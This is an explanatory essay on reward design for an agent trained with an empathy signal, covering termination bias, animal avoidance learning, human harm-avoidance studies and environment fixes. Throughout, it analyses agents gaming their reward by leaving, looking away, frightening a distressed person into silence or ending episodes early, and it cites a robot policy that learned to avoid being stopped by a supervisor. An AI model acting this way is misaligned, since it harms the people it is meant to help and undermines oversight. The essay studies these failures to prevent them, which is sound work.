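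Haste can also affect how much help the agent gives. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it couldn't see. The arm received a small penalty for every step and another for touching a pillar. It learned to pass within about 10 millimetres of the pillars, since a wider detour would have taken longer. When Hao increased their radius by 10 millimetres, the share of attempts that reached the goal without a collision fell from 92.5% to 32.9%. Making the contact penalty 25 times larger barely changed the clearance, but adding a penalty for coming near a pillar widened it to about 48 millimetres.

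The incentive is similar when comforting someone, though the comparison is loose. An agent that receives a penalty at each step while a detector picks up sobbing has no reason to keep comforting the person once the sobbing drops below the detector's threshold. It may stop while the person is still sniffling, and it may do nothing for someone who cries quietly.

### Ending the episode early

The table assumes that the scene lasts twenty steps whatever the agent does. Many training programs end an episode when something decisive happens, such as a robot falling over or reaching its goal, and count later rewards as zero. If the program ended the episode when the agent walked out, the penalties would stop too, so leaving would earn −2 under any level payout, even one that depended on the person's true state.

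Termination bias is the tendency of an agent that receives only negative rewards to end the episode by the fastest route. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) argues more generally that, in tasks without discounting, the best policy ends the episode if every path that returns to its starting point loses reward, because continuing forever would add up to an infinite loss. Discounting weakens the effect.

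Researchers ran into this problem in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent, and the program turns *D* into a reward. One common formula, log *D*, is never positive. Another, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative, so it can lead an agent to move in circles collecting reward without finishing the task.

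Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that a formula that allows both positive and negative rewards can still cause problems. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative. Agents commonly ended the episode early to avoid further penalties instead of learning to imitate the expert.

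The clearest demonstration comes from Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They put an agent in a small grid world with four doors of different colours. Opening any door ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In one condition they fixed *D* at 0.5, so the agent received the same penalty of about −0.69 at every step and learned nothing about the task from it. It went to the nearest door. The paper's text gives a success rate of 25%, as expected if the nearest door is red a quarter of the time, but its results table gives 38%.

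When the penalty did depend on how closely the agent copied the expert, success rose to 93%. So a negative reward needn't ruin training if it also gives the agent enough information about how to finish correctly. An aversive empathy signal is closer to the constant penalty if the agent loses one point per step while the person cries, whether it is walking towards the blanket or the door.

An algorithm's name is a poor guide to whether it has this bias. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two simple tests for it. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. They ran three implementations of the same imitation algorithm. Two prolonged the episode even when every step lost a point, and did worse than random behaviour in that test. The third ended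 the episode early even when every step earned a point.

The problem also occurs outside imitation. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) subtracted 10 from every reward in a simulated pendulum-balancing task, turning them all from positive to negative. Subtracting a constant doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but here the episode ended when the pendulum fell, so the agents learned to let it fall. Average scores dropped from about 5,500 to 36 with one algorithm and from about 8,700 to 36 with another.

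Kobayashi saw the same thing in a real robot, which hung from a bar and was supposed to swing all its joints in time. Every reward was negative, and drawing too much current through the motors ended the attempt as a failure. With the usual training method, the robot learned to reach that failure "as fast as possible". There were only three runs per method, but the result agrees with the simulations.

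The mistake is still easy to make. In preliminary runs, Hao ended the episode whenever the robot arm hit a pillar, and the version with no penalty for coming near the pillars ended up with a 100% collision rate. Hao calls this a failure to learn and doesn't say why it happened, but termination bias would explain it. Under the penalties from the main experiments, an arm that wandered for the full hundred steps would lose at least 5 points, while one that hit a pillar immediately would lose 0.2. To address this, Hao let the arm pass through the pillars with a penalty, without ending the episode.

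### Fixes for termination bias

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, instead of assuming it is zero. The program then scores the agent as though it stayed in that state for ever. If *r*<sub>end</sub> is the learned reward, ending the episode is worth γ*r*<sub>end</sub>/(1 − γ) on top of the last ordinary reward. In principle, this can make endings that the expert reaches attractive and endings that the expert avoids unattractive.

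Jena and colleagues objected that the method gives all endings the same learned state. Their version of it succeeded in only 26% of episodes with the four doors. In the room, the episode might end either when the agent leaves or when the person cheers up, and a single value for both endings couldn't favour either.

Their alternative was a neutral reward, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is positive for steps that look like the expert's and negative for the rest. With this reward, an agent that finishes too early gives up the rewards it could have earned by doing the task properly. The neutral reward raised success with the four doors to 97%, and it did better than the purely negative reward in two other grid worlds that had a wrong way to finish.

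The neutral reward isn't a general solution. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested it on six tasks with simulated bodies, on a scale where 1 is roughly the expert's performance. It scored above 0.9 on two tasks, 0.32 on a third and almost exactly 0 on the other three. The formula that is never negative scored above 0.9 on all six. In at least some of the tasks where the neutral reward failed, a fall or a bad pose ends the episode, so a formula that rewards the agent for every step it survives had an advantage. Letting the reward be positive or negative isn't enough if an untrained agent receives mostly negative rewards.

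Kobayashi's fix makes the learning method rate every ending lower than it otherwise would, without changing the rewards. With negative rewards, this brought scores on the balancing task back up to about 6,000 with one algorithm and 8,100 with the other. But it slowed learning on a task where the goal was to reach the end. An agent in the room might also learn to comfort people more slowly, if comforting someone successfully ended the episode.

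Some designers add extra cost to short episodes. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) shows why with a task that costs 10 at every step until the agent succeeds. A person's demonstration takes four steps and costs 40. One policy succeeds after six steps, at a cost of 60, and another fails after three, at a cost of 30, so the failing policy looks best. The paper's remedy is to choose a length that should be enough to finish the task and add a fixed cost for each step an episode falls short of it.

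A fixed penalty of one point per missing step would lower the return for leaving the room from −2 to −20, as it should. But if comforting the person also ended the episode, the agent would be penalized for the fourteen steps it had saved, and successful help would return −20 as well. The penalty has to depend on how the person is doing after the agent leaves. A simulator can track this, but in a real building someone would have to check on the person, or the designer would have to estimate their condition.

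Another approach is to treat the end of an episode as an interruption, so that the learning method still counts the estimated value of the next state, as if the agent were going to carry on. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) recommends this for robots that a human supervisor can stop. Treating each stop as a true ending taught the robot's policy to avoid being stopped above all else, and its success at the task collapsed, even in a test where the extra reward for avoiding stops was always zero. Ending the episode worked as a punishment because it removed all the reward the policy could still have earned.

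In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a small racing car that could recover from a crash in a few seconds. The usual method treated every crash as the end and so ignored the value of all later driving, which they call a hidden penalty. They instead counted the crash and recovery as one long step and added the value of the driving afterwards, discounted for the time lost, and the car learned to drive faster.

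An agent that stays in the room faces further penalties, so ending the episode at the door gives it a hidden bonus of eighteen points. Counting the value of what comes after the door would remove this bonus, but only if the signal depends on the agent's beliefs or the person's true state. If the signal depends on the agent's senses, the corridor really is worth zero to it, so no change to how future value is counted will keep it in the room.

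Estimates of what comes after an episode ends can also be wrong, because the agent never experiences it during training. Kobayashi tested a method that ignores endings and always uses the estimate. On the balancing task with negative rewards, it scored about 6,400 with one algorithm and 61 with the other. Letting the scene continue after the agent leaves is safer, since the agent then receives the penalties instead of guessing them. A reward based on changes in believed distress avoids most of the difficulty, because staying beside someone whose distress is steady brings no penalty, so the agent gains nothing by ending the episode. But if the program records the distress as zero when the episode stops, the agent will be rewarded for relief that never happened.

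The same bias can make training look better than it is. If the only way to end the episode is to do the task, negative rewards push the agent to finish it quickly, and some designers use them for that purpose. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes shifting a learned reward so that it is always negative, because robots that earn positive rewards may put off finishing. In one of Jena and colleagues' grid worlds, reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, and the agent that received a constant, uninformative penalty succeeded every time.

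According to the documentation for imitation, a software library for training agents from human data, some standard tasks test little more than whether the learned reward has the right sign. By default, the library does not allow several algorithms to be trained on episodes of varying length. Similarly, if an agent learns to comfort people in a locked room where the episode ends as soon as the crying stops, a fixed penalty of one point per step, unrelated to anyone's distress, might have taught it the same behaviour.

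## What an unskilled agent learns first, and whether it lasts

The returns worked out so far assume an agent that has tried every response, which an untrained agent hasn't. *Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016), a review of how animals learn under threat, points out that a learner has to discover what an action does by trying it. So even if helping earns the most under the designer's signal, an agent that has never comforted anyone has no experience to learn this from.

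### How often each response comes up

Suppose the agent in the room can take five actions at each step and at first chooses at random. One action is walking out of the door. Comforting the person takes four particular actions in order: turning towards them, picking up the blanket, carrying it over and putting it round their shoulders. The agent will leave with its first action in about 1 of every 5 attempts, but will get all four helping actions right in a row in about 1 of every 625 (0.2⁴). It will therefore leave 125 times as often as it helps.

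The first three helping actions bring no relief. An agent that carries the blanket halfway across the room and drops it gets the same penalty as one that stood still, so it has no signal that it was making progress.

Animals also start out much more likely to make some responses than others. According to *Avoidance learning*, rats can learn to avoid a shock by rearing up on a running wheel, but they learn much faster if they only have to run. The psychologist Bolles argued that frightened animals first try their species' natural defences, such as fleeing or freezing, and try other things only when those fail. An artificial agent has no such instincts, but random movement in a room with an open door similarly favours leaving.

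The corridor may also make leaving easier to learn. Rats learn bar pressing faster when it lets them into a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. An agent that leaves reaches a different-looking place with no crying, while an agent that helps stays in the room where the crying happened.

### The push on each response

Many training methods keep a number for each response, its preference, and use a formula called the softmax to turn preferences into probabilities. The probability of a response is *e* raised to its preference, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the responses. A policy-gradient method changes the preferences in whatever direction raises the expected return fastest. For a response with probability π and value *Q*, the push on its preference is

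π(*Q* − *V*)

where *V* is the average value of all the responses, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each one. A response gains if it is better than average, and it gains more if the agent already chooses it often.

For simplicity, we can treat leaving and helping as single responses and count everything else as doing nothing. If leaving is worth 5 more than doing nothing and helping is worth 10 more, then *V* is 0.2 × 5 + 0.0016 × 10, or 1.016.

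| Response | Probability | Value | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.7984 | 0 | −0.811 |
| Leave | 0.2 | 5 | 0.797 |
| Help | 0.0016 | 10 | 0.014 |

The first push towards leaving is about 55 times as large as the first push towards helping, although helping is worth twice as much. A stronger empathy signal doesn't change this ratio, because doubling both values doubles both pushes. Helping would have to be worth about 84 times as much as leaving for the two pushes to start equal.

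### Why helping should win, and why it may not

If training could calculate these pushes exactly, the agent would eventually come to prefer helping. *V* stays below 10 as long as the agent sometimes does something else, so the push on helping is always positive. Doing nothing is always worse than average, so the preference for it keeps falling. Once the agent helps more often than it does nothing, *V* rises above 5. Leaving is then also worse than average, and the preference for it begins to fall.

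If each update changes the preferences by a tenth of the push, helping takes over after roughly 20,000 updates. At first, the agent's chance of helping drops from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 9,000, because the preference for leaving grows much faster.

In practice, training usually has to estimate the pushes from a sample of episodes, and it strengthens the responses that turned out better than expected. These estimates can be right on average, but the average includes the rare episodes in which the agent helps by luck. A run without such an episode provides no evidence that helping is worth anything. Even an agent that kept choosing at random would have about a one in five chance of never helping in 1,000 episodes, and an agent that is learning to leave is even less likely to help. Once it leaves nearly every time, *V* is close to 5, so leaving turns out about as well as the agent expects and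 training barely changes its behaviour.

Lloyd and Dayan describe the same trap in animals. An animal that believes it can't control something unpleasant, and so doesn't explore, will never discover that it could have got rid of it.

### Learning to stay away

Leaving the room ends a penalty that has already begun. The agent may go on to avoid the room altogether, and psychologists long found this kind of learning hard to explain. In a typical experiment, a tone warns a rat that a shock is coming, and the rat can prevent the shock by running to the other side of its box. If it runs in time, it gets no shock. But a rat gets no shock most of the time anyway, so it is odd that the absence of one should reinforce running.

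Orval Mowrer's answer was the two-factor theory. First the rat learns that the tone predicts a shock, so the tone becomes frightening. Then the rat runs, which gets it away from the tone or turns the tone off, and the drop in fear reinforces running. On this account, the rat is escaping the tone, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

Lloyd and Dayan connect this theory to a reinforcement learning method called the actor-critic. The critic learns the value of each situation, and the actor learns which action to take there. Both learn from the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* adds that such models also incorporate a rival family of theories, in which animals choose the response with the best expected long-term outcome.

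Suppose the agent has heard enough crying for its critic to value the room at −7. In the corridor on the way there, it can hear muffled sobs. Because the corridor leads to the room, the critic comes to value the corridor at about −7 too, which corresponds to Mowrer's conditioned fear. Now suppose the agent turns round when it hears the sobs. It gets no reward, but it has moved from a situation worth −7 to one worth 0. The prediction error is +7, so the actor becomes more likely to turn round next time.

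The corridor now usually leads back to safety, so the critic's estimate of its value rises towards 0, and turning round eventually brings the agent almost no relief. The room's value stays at −7 because the agent no longer goes in.

Mowrer's theory doesn't explain every case of avoidance. Rats learn to avoid shocks that arrive at regular intervals without any warning, and the theory can explain this only if the passage of time counts as the warning. People can also learn to avoid something that has never hurt them. But the actor-critic version of the theory almost literally describes one common algorithm for training an agent from scratch by reward.

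### After the danger has gone

In an experiment by Solomon and colleagues, dogs learned to jump a barrier when a buzzer warned of a shock. The experimenters then sounded the buzzer many times without shocks, which normally removes fear, but the dogs kept jumping long after the shocks had stopped. This was hard to reconcile with Mowrer's theory that fear drives avoidance.

One explanation is that a dog that always jumps never finds out what would happen if it stayed. It still expects a shock if it stays, but it needn't be afraid because it jumps. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* proposes a slightly different explanation, in which the warning comes to predict safety with practice and so prompts the response without fear.

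*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with rodents. At first the animals had no way out, and a shock came about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then let them jump to a safe compartment and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped faster and faster, even though the shocks had stopped. They kept this up for many trials, but by trial 270 they were staying in the first compartment past the time when the shock used to come.

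Moutoussis and colleagues use a simulated learner, much like the agent in the corridor, to explain why avoidance persists and why it fades. Jumping early keeps the learner away from the later moments of the trial, so those moments keep their bad values. Occasionally it jumps a little late by mistake, nothing happens, and one of those values improves. It then jumps late slightly more often, and the avoidance slowly fades. Recovery depends on these mistakes, so an agent that makes fewer of them will take longer to recover.

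Human anxiety doesn't seem to fade like this, and avoidance alone can't explain why. Suppose someone thinks a café has a 10% chance of being safe, and that an unsafe one would bring humiliation on 80% of visits. By Bayes' rule, one uneventful visit should raise their confidence that it is safe to 36%, and a second to 74%. Moutoussis and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that some people instead count an uneventful visit as a near miss, so that it confirms the fear.

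Avoidance also fades faster when the animal has to give something up for it. In *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024) gave hungry rats a platform where they were safe from shocks but couldn't press a lever for food. Once the shocks stopped, the rats used the platform significantly less after a single session, in both experiments that tested this. López-Moraga and colleagues attribute the rapid decline to the lost food, but they had no group of rats that could avoid the shocks without losing food, so the comparison is with older studies.

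A drawback to avoidance doesn't always discourage it so well in people. Healthy volunteers in *Costly pain avoidance and its impact on the modulation and extinction* went on avoiding pain even when this made the pain harder to predict. In several of the virtual-reality experiments in *The CogLearn Toolkit for Unity*, participants still kept some distance from a cue that was no longer dangerous, despite instructions to approach it.

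Unlike the shock in the shock box, the crying person's distress is still there. But the agent may have since learned somewhere else how to comfort people. The room's value of −7 dates from when the agent couldn't do anything about the crying. If the agent turns back in the corridor every time, it won't discover that the room is now worth entering.

### Whether early habits last

*Shard Theory* gives a reason to think that a bad start could have lasting effects. In Udell's account, a baby's first shards are crude, such as "reach for the bright red disc". Reaching for red discs gets the baby more lollipops, and their reward strengthens the reaching. A reinforcement learner's actions partly determine what it learns from next, unlike those of a program trained on a fixed set of examples.

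More capable shards can do this deliberately. Udell imagines a student who turns down a top law school, despite the well-paid career it would lead to, because being there would feed an egotistical streak the student already dislikes. A drinker who stays away from the bar does something similar. By the same reasoning, an early shard for getting away from crying would keep the agent out of the places where a shard for comforting people could form.

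Byrnes is much more doubtful that early learning lasts. In the discussion under *Against empathy-by-default*, a reader suggested that people are kind partly because kindness usually benefits them, starting in childhood. Byrnes answered that children also learn not to drive cars, but start driving without hesitation once they are old enough. Byrnes had given up a childhood bedtime, hobbies and religious practices just as easily. On this view, people stop wanting something when it no longer leads, directly or indirectly, to anything they find rewarding in itself.

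Byrnes allows that a childhood habit may last if the adult still finds it more appealing than the alternatives, or if no alternative ever comes to mind. For example, someone raised in a religious community might stay religious by default until they move to a city and share a flat with atheists. Byrnes doesn't think a failure to think of alternatives explains kindness, because the idea of being selfish occurs to everybody.

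Matthew Barnett defended a version of the view that habits last. He argued that people learn that hurting others doesn't benefit them and then adopt not hurting others as a moral principle, which is why they don't start hurting each other as soon as circumstances change. Byrnes replied that using a bookmark is also nearly always a good idea, yet people don't hesitate to go without one when a book is too fragile. He thinks moral rules are different because people have an innate drive to do what those they admire would approve of.

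Neither side has experimental evidence, but each depends on certain conditions. Byrnes's kind of unlearning requires the agent to notice that a habit is no longer useful. People know when they are old enough to drive, but an agent that avoids distressed people gets no similar signal when it has become good enough at comforting them to stop avoiding them. If the agent learns only from its own experience, can choose where it goes and explores less as training goes on, the early habit can keep it away from the experiences that would change the habit, as shard theory describes.

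Leaving ends a penalty that depends on the senses every time, so by Byrnes's own account the agent has no reason to stop wanting to leave. It will come to prefer something else only if it first discovers a better option. Helping is easier to unlearn. If the agent spends a month with someone in chronic pain whom no blanket will comfort, the thought "this person feels better when I help" stops predicting relief, and the agent may unlearn it.

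Byrnes's account fits better when training continues and the agent keeps meeting distress it can't avoid, or when leaving starts to mean giving something up, as the rats gave up food by going to the platform. It also fits an agent that can work out what helping would do without trying it. If training stops, the agent keeps whatever it had learned by then, so there is little left for either account to explain.

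### How people learn to avoid harming others

Psychologists call an agent a model-based learner if it uses a model of how the world works to predict the consequences of its actions. A model-free learner goes only by how well each action has turned out before. If a road is closed on the way home, a model-based learner can plan another route, while a model-free learner has to find one by trial and error. A model-free learner is more likely to keep leaving instead of learning to help, so it matters which kind of learning people use when somebody else may get hurt.

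Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, studied this in 36 people who made 9,792 choices in total. A participant picked one of two pictures, which led to one of two coloured zones. There the participant picked another picture and found out whether it led to a shock. In some blocks the shocks were for the participant and in others for a stranger. At the end, the participant and the stranger each received a tenth of the shocks built up for them.

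Each picture at the first stage led to its usual zone 70% of the time and to the other zone 30%. Suppose a participant picks a picture, lands in the less likely zone, and a shock follows. A model-free learner will avoid that picture next time because choosing it led to a shock. A model-based learner will pick it again because it usually leads away from the zone where the shock happened.

People used both kinds of learning. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The difference came mainly from people switching pictures more often after a shock to the stranger than after a shock to themselves. They took the layout of the task into account equally in both cases. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that not harming others matters so much in social life that people may quickly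 make it a habit.

The study suggests that another person's pain prompts people to follow a quick rule, "that hurt them, so do something else", without considering why it hurt them. Following the rule left the stranger no worse off, because planning ahead produced no better results in this version of the task. The study doesn't show that people learn to escape by habit, because the participants couldn't leave or look away.

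A later study found that people tracked another person's pain more flexibly. In *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict* (Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2023), 79 online participants chose between two symbols. One usually earned them more money and gave somebody else a painful shock. The other usually earned them less and gave a painless shock. Participants saw the results as videos of a face reacting, and believed that another person would later receive some of the shocks, though nobody did.

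After ten choices, the experimenters announced that either the money or the shocks would stop, and looked at the next choice. People who had mostly been choosing the kinder symbol kept choosing it when the money stopped. When the shocks stopped, they chose the two symbols about equally often. Someone who had learned only that one symbol was better overall would have kept choosing it in both cases, so these participants must have learned about the money and the shocks separately. They didn't switch completely to the more lucrative symbol, apparently because they cared less about the money and had learned less about it.

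This looks model-based, since people who adjust like this are more likely to be planning ahead. But Fornari and colleagues suggest that people may know what kind of outcome each action brings, yet skip the harder reasoning about unusual routes that Lockwood's task required, which would make the two results compatible. The same group also scanned 25 people and found that brain activity associated with seeing pain tracked unexpected shocks about equally in those who favoured money and those who favoured kindness. With so few people, they could have missed a modest difference, but it seems that a person can register someone's pain quite accurately and still choose the money.

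Two other studies used rewards instead of shocks. In *Prosocial learning*, Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues (2023) found no difference in how 36 people learned for themselves and for a partner, but the partner was sitting next to them and grading their performance. In *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, Huang, Du and Zhen (2026) tested 92 adults who were earning points for themselves or for an anonymous stranger. Participants planned less for the stranger, and because planning more earned more points in this task, they earned an average of 624 points for the stranger and 662 for themselves. The gap in planning was smaller in people who generally gave more weight to others' interests.

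People can plan on someone else's behalf but often don't, and whether they do seems to depend on who is watching and how much they care. So a designer who copies human learning can't count on getting an agent that thinks through how to help. If the agent also gets one combined reward for money and distress, and learns only the total value of each action, it can't tell which part of that value came from the person feeling better.

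### Giving helping a chance

An agent needs to be passable at comforting people, though not good at it, before training with the empathy signal begins. If its chance of leaving is still 0.2, the first pushes towards leaving and helping are equal once its chance of helping reaches about 0.08. Helping takes four actions in a row, so the agent has to get each one right about 53% of the time, up from 20%. If helping starts out as likely as leaving, at 0.2, the push towards helping is three and a half times as large.

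The most direct remedy is to teach the skill first. The designer could train the agent to fetch and deliver blankets as an ordinary task, or start some episodes with the agent beside the person and already holding the blanket, so that one right action is enough. Experimenters have pretrained rats similarly, using chocolate. The risk is that the agent might learn to help only for the reward. Byrnes distinguishes people who are kind because it benefits them from people who find someone else's happiness rewarding in itself, and expects the first group to stop being kind when it no longer benefits them. An agent that learned to deliver blankets for points might likewise stop when it no longer gets points. It seems safer to use points only until the agent can do the task, and then let relief at the person's recovery reinforce helping.

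Demonstrations also solve the problem of finding four actions in the right order, because the agent can copy the whole sequence. But they can teach avoidance just as well. People learn to fear dogs by watching someone who is afraid of them, or by hearing that dogs attack people. A large collection of human behaviour will include many people who find a reason to leave the room, so the designer has to choose what the agent sees. Copying also doesn't determine what the agent thinks the blanket is for.

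A pretrained model, such as a language model, has already learned that a blanket can help someone and that a door is a way out. Helping is among the first options it will consider, and it can predict that helping will work before trying it. This rules out Byrnes's case in which a habit lasts because no alternative comes to mind. Pretraining raises the probability of helping well above 0.0016, but it may also make escape and distraction more likely, since the model has also learned about mute buttons and polite excuses. The designer would need to measure how often the model does each before training starts.

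Earlier experience can also discourage an agent from trying. In the original learned helplessness experiments, dogs that had received inescapable shocks later failed to escape from shocks even when they could. Lloyd and Dayan describe a model in which the animal generalises from the first situation to the second, concludes that it has little control, and so sees little value in exploring. An agent that has met a lot of distress it couldn't relieve might give up in the same way. Its early training should therefore include many people it can comfort.

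The designer can also force the agent to explore. The usual method is to make it act at random now and then, but that hardly helps here. If an agent that always leaves takes a random action 10% of the time, its chance of making each helping move is 0.02, and its chance of making all four is about 1 in 6 million. A bonus for trying unfamiliar things directs exploration better, though the agent may try the many unfamiliar things in a room that don't comfort anyone.

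Blocking the exit is more reliable. Therapists use a comparable method, exposure with response prevention, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients agree to enter a situation they fear without doing what they normally do to feel safe. When Moutoussis and colleagues simulated this, the feared states only had to lose enough of their negative value for the learner to start visiting them again. Ordinary experience then removed the rest.

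That worked because the shocks had stopped. An agent shut in with a crying person it can't comfort keeps losing a point at every step, so the low value it gives the room is accurate, and it may learn that nothing it does makes any difference. The door should stay open until the agent has some idea how to use the blanket.

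## Designing the environment so that helping beats leaving

Once an agent can sometimes comfort people, the designer can arrange its environment so that comforting them is more rewarding than leaving. The designer can prevent the agent from leaving, penalize it for leaving, have it meet the same person repeatedly, or use an empathy signal that continues after it leaves.

In the twenty-step example, an agent whose signal depends on its senses earns −2 by leaving. Helping earns −6 if it works and −20 if it fails. If it works with probability *p*, it therefore earns, on average,

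−6*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = −20 + 14*p*

Even help that always works earns only −6, so leaving scores higher as long as the door is open and using it carries no penalty. The table shows how reliable a single attempt at helping must be for helping to beat leaving under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Leaving earns | Helping earns more if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Open door | −2 | never |
| Locked door | not possible | at all (compared with doing nothing) |
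| Leaving costs 5 points | −7 | more than 93% of the time |
| Leaving costs 11 points | −13 | more than 50% of the time |
| Duties keep bringing the agent back | −10 | more than 71% of the time |
| Half the penalty continues outside | −11 | more than 64% of the time |
| The whole penalty continues outside | −20 | at all |

### Locking the door

A locked door prevents leaving, but looking away still earns −1 and frightening the person into silence earns −3, both better than the score for perfect help. A microphone on the ceiling would solve the problem of looking away, but not of frightening, because a frightened person who has gone quiet sounds the same as a contented one.

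If the designer closes off those responses too, the agent learns to bring the blanket when it hears crying. Training doesn't make it more or less inclined to leave, because it never has the chance. If it is then moved to a building with ordinary doors and is still learning, it will sooner or later wander out, lose two points instead of six, and start to leave. If it has stopped learning, its behaviour depends on what it learned in the locked room. Two agents could have identical training records, yet one that wants the person to feel better would have no reason to leave, while one that seeks its own relief would leave if it understood doors.

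Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, built a game that prevents leaving in a different way. Two characters, Frog and Toad, cross a scrolling landscape and lose energy on rough ground. A character with no energy can't move, and the landscape scrolls only if both advance, so when one runs out, both are stuck. Either character can give up one unit of energy to give the other two. Frog therefore has to rescue Toad to keep scoring, whether or not Toad's trouble bothers it.

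Wyrick wrote a function that labelled the approximately best move in each position, then trained the network to match those labels. The network chose the best move in about 92% of test positions. It received no penalty when Toad was in trouble and no relief afterwards, so the experiment provides little evidence about what relief reinforces.

Wyrick was mainly looking for neurons that respond in the same way to trouble for either character. In one network, four of the seventeen first-layer neurons did. This overlap was strongest early in training and declined as the network got better at the game. This roughly matches Byrnes's argument that a learner comes to separate its own situation from other people's.

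### Making leaving expensive

The exit cost is the reward an agent gives up by leaving. It might be the pay for a task that the agent can only do in the room. If it is *C*, leaving earns −2 − *C*, and helping is better when

*C* > 18 − 14*p*

For helping to beat leaving, the exit cost must exceed 4 points if help always works and 11 if it works half the time. A lower exit cost is enough if the agent can try again after a failure. At *p* = 0.5, its average return from persisting is −10.75, so any exit cost above 8.75 makes helping the better choice.

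The rewarded task should also require the agent to watch the person. Otherwise the agent can stay in the room, face the wall and keep its reward. Helping is better than looking away only if looking away reduces the agent's reward by more than 19 − 14*p*.

A more serious weakness of a fixed exit penalty is that it can teach the agent to comfort people who are mildly upset and abandon those who are desperate. Suppose help always works, the penalty for leaving is 5 points, and the agent loses one point per step while a person weeps quietly. The agent helps, because the exit penalty only has to exceed 4 to make helping the better choice. If the person sobs so hard that the agent loses two points per step, that threshold doubles to 8, and the agent leaves. The designer could make the exit penalty rise with the person's distress, but that amounts to letting part of the distress signal follow the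 agent.

Penalties for leaving also tend to disappear after training. An agent that stayed to keep its pay has a reason to leave on its day off, when leaving no longer affects its pay. It may have developed some concern for the person by then, since it will have helped many times and felt relief each time the person recovered. That is possible under shard theory, but the penalty does nothing to ensure it.

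### Meeting the same person again

Suppose the agent has duties that require it to be in the room for two of every four steps. If it avoids the person the rest of the time, it still senses crying for ten of the twenty steps and loses 10 points. Helping is then better if *p* is above about 0.71. The duties also have to keep the agent's attention on the person. If it could turn to the wall one step into each of its five visits, it would lose only 5 points, and even perfect help would score worse than avoiding the person.

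Repeated contact can also make helping better than leaving over longer periods. Suppose the agent visits someone every day who cries at each visit until the agent comforts them, and is then fine for good. The agent loses two points each time it leaves, but loses six points only once if its help works reliably. Helping therefore loses fewer points if there are more than three visits. If help works only half the time, and the agent leaves after a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile when more than six visits remain.

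An agent can learn this only if its training connects one visit with the next. If each visit is a separate episode, leaving always yields −2, and the person's crying the next day never lowers that return. Putting all the visits into one long episode helps, but discounting can cancel the benefit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and visits that begin 100 steps apart, leaving every time, forever, gives a discounted return of about −3.1, while reliably helping gives about −5.9. Helping is better only if the visits begin no more than about 41 steps apart. The agent also has to work out that today's quiet is due to yesterday's blanket, which is a hard credit assignment problem.

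Repeated contact teaches an agent that the people it neglects will still be there next time. This doesn't apply to strangers, or to a patient who goes home tomorrow. An agent that learns this well may comfort the people on its regular round and walk past everyone else. If it can influence its own schedule, it may also arrange to avoid difficult people.

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) had two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no option to leave. Each earned 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other got nothing. Each agent weighted its partner's payoff by λ and its own by 1 − λ. When λ was high enough for both agents, they kept cooperating. Agents that could predict their partner but gave its payoff no weight mostly defected.

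When one agent cared much more than the other, the less caring one exploited it. The payoffs explain why. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives the defector 4, which looks worthwhile in a single round if the agent's λ is above 0.2. An agent that cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives 3, which requires a λ above 0.4. An agent with λ above 0.4 will therefore cooperate in any given round whatever its partner does.

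In this model, concern is a weight that the experimenters set, and nobody is distressed. But the result illustrates that leaving is sometimes right. If a designer trains an agent never to walk away from an upset person, someone who notices this can cry to keep it from leaving.

### Letting the signal follow the agent

An agent that leaves may still hear some of the crying through the walls. If it registers a fraction *f* of the crying, it loses 2 points plus 18*f* by leaving, which is equivalent to adding an exit penalty of 18*f*. Reliable help is better than leaving once *f* exceeds 22%, and help that works half the time is better once *f* exceeds 61%. If leaving doesn't reduce the crying penalty at all, any chance of success makes helping worthwhile, ignoring the effort involved.

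A signal can follow the agent without tracking the person's condition. For example, a microphone in the room could transmit the person's crying to the agent wherever it went, but the agent could still stop the signal by frightening the person into silence. If the signal depends on the person's true state, or on accurate beliefs about it, the agent can't stop it by leaving, looking away or frightening the person. None of the other designs prevents all three.

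Making relief depend on the other person's recovery also makes credit assignment easier, because recovery then predicts relief every time. Since leaving never brings relief, the agent doesn't have to unlearn a habit of escaping.

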